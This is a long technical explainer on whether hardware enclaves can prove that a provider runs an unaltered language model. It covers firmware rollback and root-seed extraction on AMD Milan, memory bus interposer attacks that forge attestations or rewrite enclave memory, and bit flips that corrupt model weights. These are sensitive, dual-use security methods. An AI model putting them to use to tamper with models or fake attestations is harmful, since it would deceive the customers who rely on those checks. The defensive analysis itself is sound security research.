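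Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root seed from EPYC Milan (7003 series) processors, the first to support SEV-SNP. They only had to control the host's software and replace the motherboard's firmware, which a server's management tools allow, and needed no physical access to the chip.

The attackers first rolled the firmware back to an early version and used a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021 to run their own code on the secure processor, the separate processor that signs attestations. AMD cannot fully remove this flaw from existing chips, because part of the cause is in start-up code permanently built into them. Running their own code gave the attackers only the secret for the old version, as AMD intended. They then found that the chip prevented its firmware from reading the root seed but not from writing to where it is stored, and they developed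 two independent ways to use this mistake to recover the seed.

With the root seed, an attacker can sign valid reports for any firmware version, including versions that AMD has not yet released, so requiring the latest version does not protect a customer. The check for StackWarp also fails on these chips, because the attacker can forge the minimum microcode version that AMD tells customers to look for. An attacker who can forge reports does not need StackWarp, since they can run an altered model with no protection and present it as the intended one.

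AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), published on May 12, covers only the first stage. It describes a "legacy attack" that AMD mitigated in 2021 and does not work on modern firmware. It does not mention the root seed. Shen and Qin had reported the second stage in April, and AMD replied that an internal expert saw no need for action because the attack depended on the first stage, and therefore on a flaw already disclosed.

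As AMD says, the first stage does not work while a machine runs modern firmware. But in this setting the attacker chooses the firmware. They can install the old version, extract the seed, and then return to the new version or keep the seed for use elsewhere. AMD's 2021 fix worked by limiting what an attacker could gain from old firmware, and the second stage removes that limit.

The demonstration covers only Milan. Shen and Qin found that AMD's Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors run an additional firmware check that blocks the first stage. An attacker on those chips would need another way to run code on the secure processor, and the researchers did not show whether the second stage would then succeed.

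### Revoking a stolen key

When an update cannot restore trust in a key, the manufacturer can revoke the key's certificate. TEE.fail, a paper on a physical attack on the memory bus, obtained a genuine SGX attestation key and built a bot that produced fake quotes. Intel updated its revocation lists to limit the effect of those quotes, but the verification tool that the researchers distributed kept accepting them because it used a saved copy of the old list. A hospital that downloads the list once and never refreshes it would likewise keep accepting quotes signed with keys that were revoked later.

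Intel could respond because the researchers had announced what they were doing. An attacker who keeps the theft secret can go on signing with the stolen key, and Foreshadow leaves no trace in ordinary system logs.

On Milan, the problem is worse because the root seed is fixed in the chip, so AMD cannot replace it with a firmware update. A customer cannot tell which chips somebody has already attacked. AMD could revoke individual chips that it knows were attacked, but a cautious customer would have to refuse attestations from all Milan chips, including those from honest providers.

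## What protects memory from someone who holds the machine

Microcode updates and version checks can protect an enclave from software attacks, but they don't protect data that has left the processor. An enclave's weights sit in separate memory chips and travel to the processor over wires that anyone who opens the case can reach. The processor can block a write from the operating system, which has to go through it, but it can't block a write from a device attached to those wires and has to rely on cryptography to detect one.

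The second premise of the hospital's argument was that nobody can alter the enclave's data unnoticed while it is in memory. That depends on which checks the processor makes. First-generation SGX made enough checks to support the premise, but its enclaves were too small for a large language model. Servers with room for such a model make fewer checks.

### Encryption, integrity and freshness

Integrity protection lets the processor detect a value that has been changed in memory, and freshness protection lets it also detect a genuine value that is out of date. A processor can encrypt memory without providing either protection.

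Encryption alone does little to protect a model from sabotage. Server processors encrypt memory in 16-byte blocks, each of which can hold eight 16-bit weights. If an attacker changes any bit of an encrypted block, all eight weights decrypt to effectively random values. Each new value has an even chance of having its top exponent bit set, which makes its magnitude at least 2, while most weights in a language model are far smaller than 1. The chance that at least one of the eight is that large is 255 in 256. The attacker cannot choose the new values, but the experiments with single flipped bits suggest that a few weights that large in the wrong place could ruin the model.

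Integrity protection without freshness limits what an attacker can do, but they can still put back old encrypted weights with their genuine tags. They could restore only some layers, leaving the enclave running an untested mixture of two versions.

### The integrity tree in the original SGX

The original SGX used a circuit called the Memory Encryption Engine to prevent both kinds of tampering. *SecScale* (Sunny, Shrivastava and Sarangi, 2024) describes how it worked. The processor reads and writes memory in lines of 64 bytes. The engine kept a counter for each line, raised it by one whenever the line changed, and used it in the encryption, so the same weights written twice to the same place were encrypted differently each time. Each line also had an authentication tag that depended on the counter.

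The chip could not hold all the counters, so most of them sat in ordinary memory, where an attacker could try to restore their old values. The engine therefore protected them with further counters, arranged in a tree. Each node held a group of counters and a tag, which the engine calculated using a counter from the node above. The top of the tree stayed inside the processor.

Suppose the hospital's enclave loads a corrected model over the old one, in the same part of memory. This raises the counter for one line of weights from 5 to 6. If an attacker puts back the old line and its old tag, the engine detects a mismatch, because it made that tag with 5 and the counter is now 6. If the attacker also restores the old counter, the line, its tag and its counter agree with one another. But the node that holds the counter has its own tag, which depends on a counter one level up, and that counter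 also rose when the enclave wrote the correction. The attacker has to restore that node too, then the one above it, and so on. The last counter is inside the processor, where the attacker cannot change it, so the engine detects the mismatch there.

An operator with physical access to such a machine could still switch it off, but could not make it compute with altered or outdated weights by tampering with its memory. Lee, Jung and colleagues pointed out in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* that the engine left memory addresses unencrypted, so someone watching the wires could see which parts of its memory an enclave was using. That can leak secrets, but it doesn't change the model.

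### Why the tree did not scale

According to Johnson and colleagues, Intel could have protected more memory by storing more counters on the chip or by adding levels to the tree. Protected memory grows in proportion to the number of on-chip counters, while each added level multiplies it by 8. Going from 128 megabytes to 512 gigabytes is a factor of 4,096, or 8⁴, so it takes four more levels.

Each level of the tree can add another memory read before the processor has verified a line, unless the node it needs is already on the chip. Sunny and colleagues estimated the slowdown by simulating standard processor benchmarks. With a tree for a 128-megabyte enclave, the checks alone reduced performance by 17%. With Penglai, an academic design whose tree covers 512 gigabytes, they reduced it by 34%. The tree also takes up memory. On early chips, 32 of the 128 megabytes held this kind of metadata, and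 the counters for 512 gigabytes would fill more than 8 gigabytes.

Intel had expected enclaves to hold small secrets such as passwords and fingerprint data. By the time it was designing SGX for large servers, developers were putting whole applications inside enclaves, and cloud companies wanted to sell the service. Intel removed the tree, which left only a small encryption delay on each memory access. Johnson and colleagues describe this choice as a trade-off between performance and security.

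The limit on enclave memory then rose from 256 megabytes to as much as 512 gigabytes per processor with the third generation of Intel's Xeon Scalable processors, according to an Intel support article. A machine with two processors can have up to a terabyte, although some fourth- and fifth-generation processors are limited to 128 or 64 gigabytes each. A 28-gigabyte model fits comfortably within any of these newer limits. It is more than a hundred times the old limit, so an older enclave could have run it only by constantly moving pages in and out of enclave memory, which is very slow.

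Intel kept physical protection for the link between processors. In a server with two processors, an enclave on one may use memory attached to the other, and the link between them is exposed outside the chip packages. Johnson and colleagues describe encryption, integrity and replay protection for enclave traffic on that link. Intel probably treats the link and memory differently because of scale. Two processors can number their messages in sequence, whereas 512 gigabytes of memory contains about 8.6 billion lines, each of which would need its own counter.

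### What server SGX checks instead

Server SGX replaces the engine with AES-XTS, a form of the Advanced Encryption Standard better known from disk encryption. The ciphertext depends on the data, the key and the memory address, but not on a counter, so writing the same 16 bytes to the same address produces the same ciphertext until the key changes. The basic form of server SGX also has no authentication tag.

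The old tree also protected against aliasing, which an attacker can exploit without any hardware. Software may be able to configure a server's complicated memory system so that two addresses lead to the same physical location. If one address is inside the protected area and the other is outside, the processor's access rules don't help, because they apply to addresses. Johnson and colleagues warn that an attacker could use an alias to replay old data and even inject code into an enclave.

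Intel therefore added two checks. The first uses a spare bit in the error-correcting memory to record whether an enclave last wrote each line. If ordinary software reads a line that an enclave wrote, the processor returns a fixed value instead of the ciphertext. If an enclave reads a line that ordinary software wrote, the processor treats this as an attack and disables SGX.

The bit cannot distinguish one enclave from another, so it doesn't detect an alias between two addresses that are both inside the protected area. Trusted firmware checks for these aliases by testing the whole area once, when the machine starts. It also locks the memory settings so that software cannot create an alias later, but the lock doesn't stop someone who physically alters the hardware. Johnson and colleagues say that they could not add hardware to detect such aliases while the machine is running.

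Some newer processors also have an optional mode that stores a short authentication tag with each line of memory, in the space normally used for error correction (Intel, 2026). Intel's paper gives the tag's length as 28 bits in some places and 29 in others. The processor calculates the tag from the encrypted data, a secret key, the record of whether a TEE owns the line, and a value that depends on the address and the encryption key. It checks the tag whenever it reads the line. A random change would pass a 28-bit check about once in 268 million attempts.

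This mode detects altered data, data copied from another address, and data written under another key. It also improves protection against Rowhammer, which can be carried out without opening the case. That protection matters because one flipped bit of ciphertext scrambles eight weights. The mode needs no extra memory reads, but it leaves less room for error correction, which makes the memory less reliable. Because the tag involves no counter, the processor will accept an old line if it is replayed with its old tag.

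The table combines the ratings that Johnson and colleagues gave the first two designs with Intel's 2026 ratings for the optional mode.

| Does the design prevent this? | Original SGX | Server SGX | Server SGX with integrity tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software reads enclave memory | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Software changes it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Software replays old contents | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A physical attacker reads it | Yes | Yes, with a caveat | Partly |
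| A physical attacker changes it | Yes | No | Partly |
| A physical attacker replays old contents | Yes | No | No |

AES-XTS hides data from someone who sees the ciphertext once, such as a thief who removes a memory module, but not from someone who watches the ciphertext change. Intel's 2026 paper downgrades the basic design from "yes" to "partial" on this point.

Other descriptions of SGX suggest stronger protection. Intel still describes the enlarged enclave memory as "integrity-protected" in a support article last reviewed in June 2026, without saying that this refers to software attacks. Sunny and colleagues also say that server SGX provides integrity and lacks only freshness. For a buyer worried about the operator, Johnson and colleagues' table is the safer guide, since it separates the two kinds of attacker. Sunny and colleagues list AMD's SEV-SNP, Intel's TDX and Arm's Confidential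 Compute Architecture as lacking freshness too, so switching to another manufacturer would not restore it.

### Three attacks on the memory bus

In 2025, researchers published three practical attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit placed between the processor and a memory module. Battering RAM lets the attacker alter an enclave's memory, while WireTap and TEE.fail only read encrypted traffic. All three can yield the keys needed to forge SGX attestations.

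The WireTap attack, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, exploits the lack of a counter in AES-XTS. Because the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same ciphertext, someone who watches long enough can build a dictionary that matches ciphertexts to their contents. This works when the data can take only a few possible values, as happens at certain steps of signing a message. The researchers used it to extract an SGX attestation key from servers with DDR4 memory, the generation before the current one. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 forum analysis, they then joined the test version of the Secret Network blockchain with a forged attestation and received the seed from which the network derives its secrets.

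Battering RAM, by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, creates the kind of alias that Intel's firmware checks for at startup. The interposer behaves normally during that check, then at the flip of a switch redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls (The Hacker News, 2025). According to KU Leuven, the device costs less than 50 euros and works on both Intel and AMD servers. Intel and AMD had released software fixes for BadRAM, a related attack the same team published in 2024, but those fixes did not stop Battering RAM.

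Intel acknowledges that Battering RAM gives an attacker arbitrary read and write access to SGX memory. One reason an alias is so powerful is that server SGX encrypts every enclave's memory with the same key. An attacker can write their own enclave and replay another enclave's ciphertext at an address that the operating system has since reassigned to the attacker's enclave, which can then decrypt it.

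Battering RAM contradicts premise 2. The provider could rewrite the model's weights after the hospital's program had checked them, and the hospital would still hold a genuine quote. The researchers did not try this on a model, but someone who can write anywhere in the enclave can already change the weights.

*TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, extended WireTap's method to DDR5, the memory in current servers. The researchers built their equipment from second-hand parts for less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of watching a memory bus at about $170,000. They also needed control of the operating system to steer the data of interest to the one memory channel they could observe and to pause the enclave at the right moments. A dishonest operator already has that control, but an outside thief might not.

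The researchers targeted the Intel enclave that certifies a machine's attestation keys. To make a signature, this enclave calculates a table of known numbers and then looks up one entry for every few bits of a secret number. The researchers recorded the ciphertext of each entry as the enclave wrote the table. When the enclave read an entry back, they recognised its ciphertext and learned the corresponding bits. One signature was enough to calculate the certification key. They could then create and certify their own attestation keys and sign any SGX or TDX report on an ordinary computer. According to the forum analysis, the attack takes about 15 minutes, and one forged quote with nonsensical measurements still passed with Intel's highest trust rating.

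TEE.fail extracted the key from a machine that had every security update, which makes the attack harder to deal with than most of the software attacks. After Plundervolt, a customer could refuse machines without the fix, but TEE.fail has no fix to check for. Chuang and colleagues also used forged attestations to pass off unprotected work on a graphics processor as confidential.

Better protection for Intel's own enclaves would not solve the problem, because Chuang and colleagues also took a private key directly from the enclave of a Secret Network node, without attacking the attestation system. The key that signs the hospital's summaries could be exposed in the same way, and the provider could then use it to sign answers from any model. On AMD's newest servers, the researchers extracted a signing key from an ordinary cryptographic library inside a confidential virtual machine. The Hacker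 News (2025) notes that those servers had Ciphertext Hiding switched on, a feature that stops the hypervisor from reading a guest's encrypted memory, but an interposer doesn't go through the hypervisor.

Intel's announcement about the attack, *TEE.fail* (2025), says that the two earlier methods were specific to third-generation Xeon machines with DDR4. So on DDR5, these researchers have shown how to read an enclave's memory and forge its attestations, but not how to rewrite that memory. Building an interposer that alters DDR5 traffic may be considerably harder. However, a provider with a forged attestation does not need to rewrite an enclave's memory, because it can run the altered model outside any enclave.

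### Physical attacks as out of scope

Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by saying that both assume an attacker with direct access to the hardware, which its memory encryption was never meant to withstand. It cited the paper by Johnson and colleagues, first published in 2021, and said it would not enter the attacks in the public catalogue of security flaws. It took the same position on TEE.fail. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD likewise said that physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP, so it plans no mitigation.

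Intel recommended the optional integrity tags, which are available on fifth-generation Xeon processors and on Xeon 6 processors with performance cores. Intel says the tags can provide additional protection against alias-based attacks such as Battering RAM. They don't protect against WireTap or TEE.fail, because those attacks don't change any data. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no microcode update can change how existing processors encrypt memory.

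Software can make dictionary attacks harder. Intel suggests mixing random values into data that has few possible values, and changing those random values on every write. A random value added only once makes the attacker's dictionary larger but doesn't eliminate it. Intel's method could help a programmer protect a signing key, but it needs extra storage and doesn't detect changed weights.

Intel's position is consistent, and Intel disclosed the product's omissions in its 2021 table. But the position concedes the point in dispute, because Intel explicitly declines to promise that premise 2 holds on a large SGX server when the operator is the adversary.

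Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes the purpose of a TEE as separating who runs the chip from who secures it and from who controls the data. The processor can maintain that separation against software attacks, but whoever runs the chip also decides who may open the case, so the customer again depends on that party for protection against physical attacks.

### What a guarded data centre adds

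Intel and AMD both expect physical security at the data centre to provide the protection that the memory lacks. A large cloud company has locked rooms, cameras and staff who log their work, and installing an interposer means taking a server out of service and opening it. A remote intruder with a stolen administrator's password cannot do that, and neither can another customer who rents part of the same machine. For a hospital worried about either of these attackers, an enclave in a guarded building is a reasonable defence.

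Building security gives less protection against people who are allowed inside. KU Leuven mentions maintenance staff and government surveillance as routes to the necessary access, and says that the attack leaves no trace. A company could reduce the risk from maintenance staff by requiring two people to be present whenever anyone opens a server. If the company itself is the adversary, its guards can't be relied on to stop it, because they work for it.

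Chuang and colleagues found that many services use TEEs to avoid trusting an operator. Several blockchain networks let anyone join with a machine that passes attestation, wherever it is, so the operator may have physical access to it. The same is true of a network that runs models on independently owned machines, as 0G does, since an owner may keep the machine at home. WireTap recommends that networks require further permission before anyone can join as a trusted node. That advice is sensible, but it means networks must again decide which operators to trust.

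### Proving who operates the machine

An ordinary quote doesn't show who runs a machine, so a customer who trusts a particular cloud company needs some way to confirm that the machine belongs to that company rather than to someone with an interposer. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, September 2026) proposes a simple way to do this.

Every processor with a TEE has a unique identifier, which appears in its attestation or in the manufacturer's certificates. When the company installs a machine, it reads this identifier and signs a certificate for it. The customer checks the attestation as usual, then checks the company's certificate and compares its identifier with the one in the attestation. If they differ, the attestation came from another machine.

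An attacker can't pass this check with a key stolen from a chip the trusted company never owned. The manufacturer's certificates tie each SGX or TDX attestation key to the chip it came from, so an attacker who extracts a key with TEE.fail can sign only as that chip, which has no certificate from the company. The company can also revoke its certificate when it sells a machine or suspects a compromise, without waiting for Intel or AMD.

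In Sakurai's tests, the extra check added about 5.2 milliseconds on a TDX machine, or 36% of the time that ordinary verification took. On SGX it added about 5.5 milliseconds, or only 4.5%, because ordinary verification in that test included a call to a remote verification service. The hospital would face this delay once for each attestation, not for each letter, so it is negligible.

Several other schemes provide similar evidence. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements work in nearly the same way, but only for SGX and TDX. AMD can issue signing keys tied to a cloud provider, though apparently not to other organisations. Data Center Execution Assurance relies on a security component called a trusted platform module. This can be a virtual module run by the host, and some variants also use a physical one in the machine. The virtual module took about 300 milliseconds to produce its evidence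 and the physical one about 550.

All of these identify the operator but do not stop it from tampering. Sakurai excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's own machines, and leaves the organisation responsible for its premises and suppliers. If the hospital's provider is honest, TEE Anchor stops an impostor from taking its place. If the provider is the adversary, it can sign a valid certificate for a machine with an interposer inside. If the hospital discovered the fraud, it would know whom to blame, which may deter a provider with a reputation to lose.

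The Proof of Cloud Alliance tries to avoid relying on the operator's word. Several independent organisations jointly keep a public register of chips and their locations, and a majority must approve each addition. Sakurai lists the evidence the alliance may require, including in-person visits by members and tamper-evident radio tags, and criticises the cost. But these checks give a customer who distrusts the operator a statement from someone else, which a certificate signed by the operator cannot provide. The evidence still covers only the building at the time of the visit, and an operator who controls the premises has many later opportunities to open the machine.

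### Restoring freshness in hardware

A processor that detected replays in large memories would defend directly against a hostile operator, because the check would happen inside the chip. Sunny and colleagues attempt this with SecScale, a design meant to protect up to 512 gigabytes without the overhead of the older integrity tree.

SecScale keeps a small protected area of 128 megabytes with the original counters and tree, and treats the rest of memory as a larger, slower store. Data moves between the two in 4-kilobyte pages. When the processor moves a page to the larger store, it encrypts the page with a new random key and calculates an 8-byte authentication tag for it. Higher-level tags, each covering a group of pages, protect these page tags. A single tree over the whole memory would need many levels, so SecScale uses about a million shallow trees, each covering 512 kilobytes. Their top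 tags take up 8 megabytes, which fit inside the small protected area.

If an attacker restores an old page with its old key and tag, the tag at the top of that page's tree no longer matches. Because the key changes at each write, the same contents should also produce a different ciphertext each time, which would make a dictionary of ciphertexts much less useful.

In SecScale, the processor saves time by starting to use a page before it has finished checking it, so altered weights could briefly enter a calculation. The processor must finish the check before it acts on any request to the operating system, so a program that needs the operating system to send its answer could not send one based on a page that fails the check. Sunny and colleagues consider the early use of unchecked pages acceptable because any detected tampering should shut the system down anyway.

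In simulation, SecScale was on average 24% slower than a processor with no protection, and about 10% faster than Penglai. The original SGX was 83% slower on the same programs, mostly because it had to move pages in and out of its small protected memory. The simulated machine had a single core, and the benchmarks were general-purpose programs, not language models.

SecScale's average slowdown may not predict how much it would slow a language model. SecScale slowed programs most when they often needed pages that were not in the 128-megabyte area, and most of the benchmarks rarely did. A typical language model reads nearly all its weights to produce each token, so a 28-gigabyte model would have to move its pages through that area repeatedly. Nobody has measured how much this would slow the model, and no manufacturer sells a processor with this design.

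## Earlier systems that ran whole models inside enclaves

Researchers began running machine learning models inside SGX enclaves in 2016, a year after the technology reached the market. Until Intel removed the integrity tree, an enclave whose program and data exceeded about 90 megabytes had to move pages in and out of protected memory. Many image classifiers needed several times that much, which is why much of the early work is about making models fit.

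Mo and colleagues' survey lists 38 TEE-based projects from 2016 to 2024, most of which use SGX, and the kinds of attack each one resists. Thirty-five of the projects protect confidentiality, but 16 of those don't protect integrity. Two protect only integrity.

### Systems designed for secrecy

In the earliest project in the survey, from 2016, Ohrimenko and colleagues trained a model on data from several parties. They designed learning algorithms whose memory accesses don't depend on the data, to stop the host from learning anything by watching which parts of memory the program uses. Mo and colleagues put the overhead at 1% to 3% compared with ordinary execution.

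Chiron (2018) lets people train a model on a cloud server without showing their data to the cloud provider. The training code belongs to a separate model owner, who keeps it private. In *Citadel*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2021) object that this assumes the model owner does not want to steal the data. People who supply data have good reason to inspect any code that will read it, but the model owner may not want to show them the code.

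Citadel deals with this conflict by dividing the work between two kinds of enclave. Training enclaves read the data and run code that the data owners can inspect. They send their results to an aggregator enclave, which runs the model owner's private code and updates the model. Before sending its result, each training enclave adds random numbers that cancel out when the aggregator sums all the results, so the aggregator learns the total but not what any one data owner contributed. Citadel took at most 1.73 times as long with SGX as without it.

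Hanzlik, Salem and colleagues (2018), in *MLCapsule*, put the enclave on the user's computer, so the user's data never leaves the machine. The company that owns the model can still hide its weights and charge for each query. Each layer of the model decrypts its own weights inside the enclave. The survey reports a slowdown of 55% to 116% over ordinary execution. Sealing does not prevent rollbacks, so a user might be able to reset the query count by restoring an old copy of the enclave's saved state. Hanzlik and colleagues advised against using the SGX processors of the time in practice because of the Foreshadow attack.

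These systems provide some integrity as a by-product, because a host that cannot write to an enclave cannot alter the model inside it. But their designers sometimes assume that no one else will tamper with the model. Zhang and colleagues, for example, assume that the data owners and the model owner follow the training procedure honestly, so their system, Citadel, does not defend against a data owner who sends false results.

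### TensorSCONE: a full framework in the enclave

Kunkel, Quoc and colleagues (2019), in *TensorSCONE*, aim to protect integrity and freshness as well as secrecy. They assume an attacker who controls the operating system and the hypervisor and can probe the memory chips, but cannot open the processor package. They exclude side channels, such as the timing of cache accesses, and attacks that stop the service.

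Kunkel and colleagues wanted developers to be able to keep using TensorFlow, Google's machine learning framework. TensorFlow constantly requests resources such as files, network connections and threads from the operating system, which in this setting is hostile. The researchers therefore ran it on SCONE, a software layer that replaces the standard library through which a program makes these requests. SCONE checks the operating system's replies for signs of manipulation, such as a pointer to the wrong part of memory.

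SCONE also protects data that leaves the enclave. It splits files into chunks, encrypts each chunk and adds an authentication tag. The information needed to check the chunks stays inside the enclave. If the model is public, the developer can choose to authenticate the files without encrypting them. SCONE protects every network connection with Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol used for ordinary web traffic. Entering and leaving an enclave is slow, so SCONE switches between the program's threads without leaving it.

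Convenience can conflict with attestation. Most people use TensorFlow from Python, which loads libraries while a program is running. The enclave's measurement doesn't include libraries loaded after launch, so SCONE blocks this by default. A developer can allow it and have SCONE authenticate each library as a file, but Kunkel and colleagues chose to support only TensorFlow's C++ interface.

Kunkel and colleagues tested the image classifier Inception-v4 on a Xeon processor with the original SGX. Without SGX, it classified 2.69 images per second. With SCONE in a simulation mode that did not use the enclave hardware, it classified 2.31, and inside a real enclave 0.85, or 32% of the speed without SGX. Most of the slowdown therefore came from the enclave hardware. They think the likely cause was paging, because the process needed about 330 megabytes of memory. Protecting the files added only about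 2% to the running time.

Developers soon had other ways to run a standard framework in an enclave. *secureTF* (2021) also builds on SCONE. In *Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning in Untrusted Clouds Made Simple* (2020), Lee, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues used Graphene to run PyTorch but published no measurements of its speed.

### Occlumency: weights outside, checked on the way in

Lee, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Occlumency*, noticed that many developers use public models, whose weights don't need to be secret. Their attacker is the cloud platform, which may try to read a user's data or sabotage the answers, for instance by altering a speech recogniser so that it issues a command the user never gave. Occlumency keeps the user's data and all the computation inside the enclave, but stores the weights in ordinary memory, where the host can read and change them.

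Before deployment, the developer hashes each layer of the model on a trusted machine, and the enclave stores the hashes. When a request arrives, the enclave copies the first layer's weights into a buffer in its own memory, hashes the copy and compares the result with the stored hash. If the hashes match, it runs the layer and frees the buffer for later weights; otherwise it stops and reports an error. Three threads copy, check and compute at the same time, each on a different layer. The enclave splits any layer too big for the buffer into blocks.

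This is faster than ordinary paging for two reasons. Public weights don't need the encryption that SGX applies to every page it moves out of an enclave. The program can also manage memory according to which layer comes next, whereas the operating system may move out a page just before the model uses it.

Intermediate results can also fill an enclave's memory. In image models, a convolution applies a small filter across the whole image. Software usually speeds this up by copying overlapping patches of the image into one large table, which repeats each value nine times with a typical filter. To save memory, Occlumency builds and multiplies the table in smaller pieces and adds up the results.

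Lee and colleagues tested eight image models with 27 megabytes to 1.06 gigabytes of weights. On average, the models took 72% longer to run with Occlumency than on the same processor without an enclave, with a range from 22% to 113%. Running the models in an enclave with ordinary paging took 6.4 times as long as running them outside.

They also compared three ways of handling the weights, which differ in the attacks they stop:

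| How the enclave handles the weights | Changed before the check | Changed just after the check | Changed after the check, then restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads them from outside without a check | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| Hashes them outside, then reads them again | Stopped | Sometimes stopped | Not stopped |
| Copies them in, then hashes the copy | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |

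The host can defeat the second method by changing the weights between the two reads, just as it could have swapped the hospital's model files. Hashing without copying slowed inference by only 2% to 4%, while hashing and copying slowed it by 27%. Most of the slowdown therefore came from moving the weights to a place where the host could not change them.

Lee and colleagues' prototype hashes the weights with xxHash, which is fast but not cryptographic. An attacker who has the public weights can calculate their hash and may be able to find altered weights that match it. A cryptographic hash would fix this weakness but would probably be slower, so the 72% figure may understate the overhead of a secure version.

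### AegisDNN: choosing which layers to protect

A self-driving car has to recognise a traffic sign within a fraction of a second. In *AegisDNN*, Xiang, Wang and colleagues found that running a whole model in an enclave was too slow for such work. The driving model PilotNet took 4.7 times as long in an enclave as on a GPU, and the image classifier AlexNet took more than 40 times as long. *AegisDNN* therefore puts only some layers in the enclave and leaves the rest unprotected on the GPU.

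The threat is an attacker who flips bits in memory, with Rowhammer or a laser, to make the model give a wrong answer. To choose which layers to protect in the enclave, Xiang and colleagues first measured the longest time each one took on the GPU and in the enclave. They then flipped bits in each layer's weights and inputs and counted how often the model's top answer changed. In AlexNet, errors in the weights of layer 19 changed the answer 39% of the time, and running that layer in the enclave added 262 milliseconds. For layer 17, the figures were 9% and 1,184 milliseconds, so layer 19 is the better one to protect.

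Measurements for single layers don't show how well a combination of layers works. If two neighbouring layers are both in the enclave, the data passing between them is also protected, and the system saves the time of copying it in and out. But a model with 22 layers has about four million possible combinations, and Xiang and colleagues estimated that testing them all for AlexNet would take 33 years. Instead, they tested a random sample of 1,024 and fitted a linear formula to predict the error rate for the rest. This took about three days. A search algorithm then looks for the combination that takes the least computing time while keeping errors below a chosen limit.

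AegisDNN was tested on seven tasks that a self-driving car might run together, using AlexNet, PilotNet and LeNet, a small model for reading signs. The attack corrupted one bit in a million, targeting bits that earlier analysis had identified as critical. The target was for at least 90% of the answers to match those of an undisturbed model. Running everything on the GPU met the deadlines, but only 58% of the answers matched. Running everything in the enclave made all the answers match but missed about 97% of the deadlines. With AegisDNN, 93% of the answers matched, and the system missed 1.5% of the deadlines and completed as many tasks as the GPU alone.

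AegisDNN was also tested on a set of tasks that included ResNet-18, an image classifier whose accuracy an earlier attack had cut from 69.8% to 0.1% by flipping 13 of its 93 million bits. Under that attack, AegisDNN gave the right answer 99.5% of the time.

These results apply only to an attacker who can flip a limited number of bits. Xiang and colleagues treat the operating system as untrusted, but assume that even a compromised one cannot easily rewrite another program's memory. An attacker with root access can do that, and could replace every layer outside the enclave. The enclave would then run its own layers correctly on the altered layers' outputs. AegisDNN cannot detect this because, unlike Slalom and SOTER, it doesn't check the GPU's computations.

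Xiang and colleagues also argue that real attackers could not find the critical bits, because they cannot see the protected layers. That argument fails for a public model, because attackers can study their own copy.

### Slowdowns and their baselines

The reported slowdowns for the systems above range from a few per cent to a factor of 40, but Mo and colleagues warn that the overheads in their table cannot be compared because researchers measured them under different conditions. Some entries give the improvement over an earlier enclave system instead of a slowdown.

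The measured overhead of an enclave depends heavily on the baseline. With Occlumency, AlexNet took at most about twice as long as on the same processor without an enclave. But Lee and colleagues also ran AlexNet on an unprotected NVIDIA P100 GPU, where it was about 125 times faster than with Occlumency. The second comparison is the relevant one for a developer who would otherwise use a GPU. A low overhead may also just mean that the model was small enough to fit in the enclave.

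### Training inside an enclave

Anyone with the publisher's hash can detect a change to a single bit of a finished model. During training there is no such hash, because nobody knows what the right weights are until training has finished. At each step, the program works out how the error would change if each weight changed slightly, which is called the gradient. It then updates the weight:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

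The learning rate is a small number that controls the size of each training step. After thousands of steps, a weight might be 0.013, but it could have been 0.014 if the program had processed the examples in a different order, and neither value would look wrong. If someone alters a weight halfway through training, later steps adjust the other weights in response, and the finished model may seem normal. Mo and colleagues note that a small malicious change to training can do great harm and be difficult or even impossible to detect.

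One possible check is to repeat the whole run and compare the results. That takes as much computation as the original run, and even two runs without tampering may give slightly different weights, because parallel processors can add numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding.

An enclave can instead provide evidence of how the weights were produced. In the basic scheme Zhang and colleagues describe, the data owners and the model owner agree on a training program, and the host loads it into an enclave. Each owner checks the attestation before sending the key to their encrypted data or model. The program could also hash the training data, the settings, the starting weights and the finished weights, and put a single hash of those hashes in its report. The resulting quote would tie the finished weights to a particular program and dataset. TensorSCONE can also generate the starting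 weights inside the enclave, so the protection covers the whole run.

Long training runs need particular care with freshness because a program normally saves its progress at intervals to resume after a failure, and the host could restart it from an old copy. Training might then repeat some steps or lose the effect of a correction. Kunkel and colleagues offer a connection to Pesos, a secure storage system, to prevent such rollbacks.

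Training also needs more memory than inference, because the program has to keep each layer's intermediate results to calculate the gradients. Zhang and colleagues used TensorSCONE to train AlexNet on tiny images, on a cloud machine with 168 megabytes of enclave memory. With batches of 8 or 16 images, training took 2.9 times as long as outside the enclave. Larger batches made training faster outside the enclave, but inside it they helped only up to a point. Citadel processed between 4.7 and 19.6 times as much data with 32 training enclaves as with one.

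### Larger enclaves and smaller pieces

In 2019, Lee and colleagues expected Intel to raise the limit on enclave memory, perhaps to 256 megabytes, but not much further. Within a few years the limit was 512 gigabytes per processor. All the image models in this section fit easily into an enclave of that size, so developers no longer need to move layers in and out. Mo and colleagues report that some companies combine these larger enclaves with Intel's instructions for matrix arithmetic and gain orders of magnitude in speed.

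The older systems relied on the integrity tree that Intel removed. TensorSCONE would probably run much faster on a large server, but it would no longer guarantee integrity and freshness against an attacker with access to the memory chips, which was one of its designers' goals. Occlumency's repeated checks might make tampering harder on such a server, since the attacker would have to alter the weights after each check. But the hashes would be in the same memory, so the attacker could try to change them too.

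In *Secure MLaaS with Temper*, Li, Li and Gao (2023) split a model across several small enclaves, which can be on different machines. Each enclave runs one part and passes its result to the next. The user attests only a "leader" enclave, which attests the others. The enclaves stay open and serve many users, which saves the time needed to load the model and the few hundred milliseconds that attestation takes on the server. Temper took at most 2.1 times as long as unprotected execution. Its main purpose is to keep users' data private.

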